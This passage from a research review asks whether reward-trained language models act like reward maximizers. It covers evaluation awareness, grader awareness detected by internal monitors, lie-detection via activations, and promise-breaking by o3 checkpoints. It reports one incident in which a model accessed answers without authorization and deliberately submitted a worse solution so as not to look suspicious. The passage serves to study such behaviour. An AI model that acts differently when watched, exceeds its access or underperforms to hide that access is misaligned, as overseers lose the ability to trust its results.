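Telling a model in a prompt that nobody is watching is a weaker test than it appears, because the model may not believe it. OpenAI notes that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model was told what the grader preferred, recognized this as a trap, and chose the option its developers would want. In such cases, the model may be honest because it suspects a trap, not because it is reluctant to lie. Partly for this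 reason, they changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

The mind game rules out hidden monitoring of people, but it has no exact equivalent for a language model. Developers can record a model's written reasoning and inspect its internal activations, which Cundy and Gleave's detector used to find lies. If an experimenter asked a model to choose a number without writing it down, the choice might leave a trace in those activations. Or the model might not choose a number until it had to answer, so there would be no earlier choice for it to misreport.

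A model can also take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. The figure covers cases in which the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. So an experimenter can't assume a model treats a task as private just because its reasoning doesn't mention being watched.

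One incident resembles the partial lies people tell in die-roll experiments. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A single incident can't show how common the behaviour is, and a reward maximizer might do the same.

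### How close models come to the maximizer

Some reward-trained models come close to the maximizer in that they choose whichever answer they predict will earn reward, even if it means breaking a promise. The late o3 checkpoint is the clearest example, but newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, developed different internal representations for more and less exploitable training tasks. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

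There is much less evidence on whether models respond to the size of a reward. Among these experiments, only Yuan and colleagues' varied the size of a payoff, and that payoff was a sum of money described in a prompt. Cundy and Gleave's models responded strongly to detection, but both people and maximizers do that, so the result doesn't show which of the two the models resemble. Varying the gain from a lie could show this, but neither of the two training experiments did so.

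Models are somewhat reluctant to lie. Before Cundy and Gleave trained it, Llama lied in about 22 percent of its answers, typically when the lie was harmless or the prompt described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. In Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, models were more likely to be honest than to lie in most cases, even when honesty meant giving up a lot. But their reluctance differs from people's. The models became more honest when they deliberated, and those that Köbis and colleagues tested followed dishonest instructions more readily than people did.

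It is also unclear how much of the reluctance comes from human writing. Yuan and colleagues studied only models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so some of the models' honesty may come from that training. The o3 checkpoints suggest that human text alone doesn't guarantee much honesty. Without safety training, the late checkpoint broke its promise in nearly nine out of ten runs before it saw any documents about graders. The early checkpoint also broke its promise in well over 40 percent of runs before it saw them, so its reluctance may have been weak even before most of the reinforcement learning.
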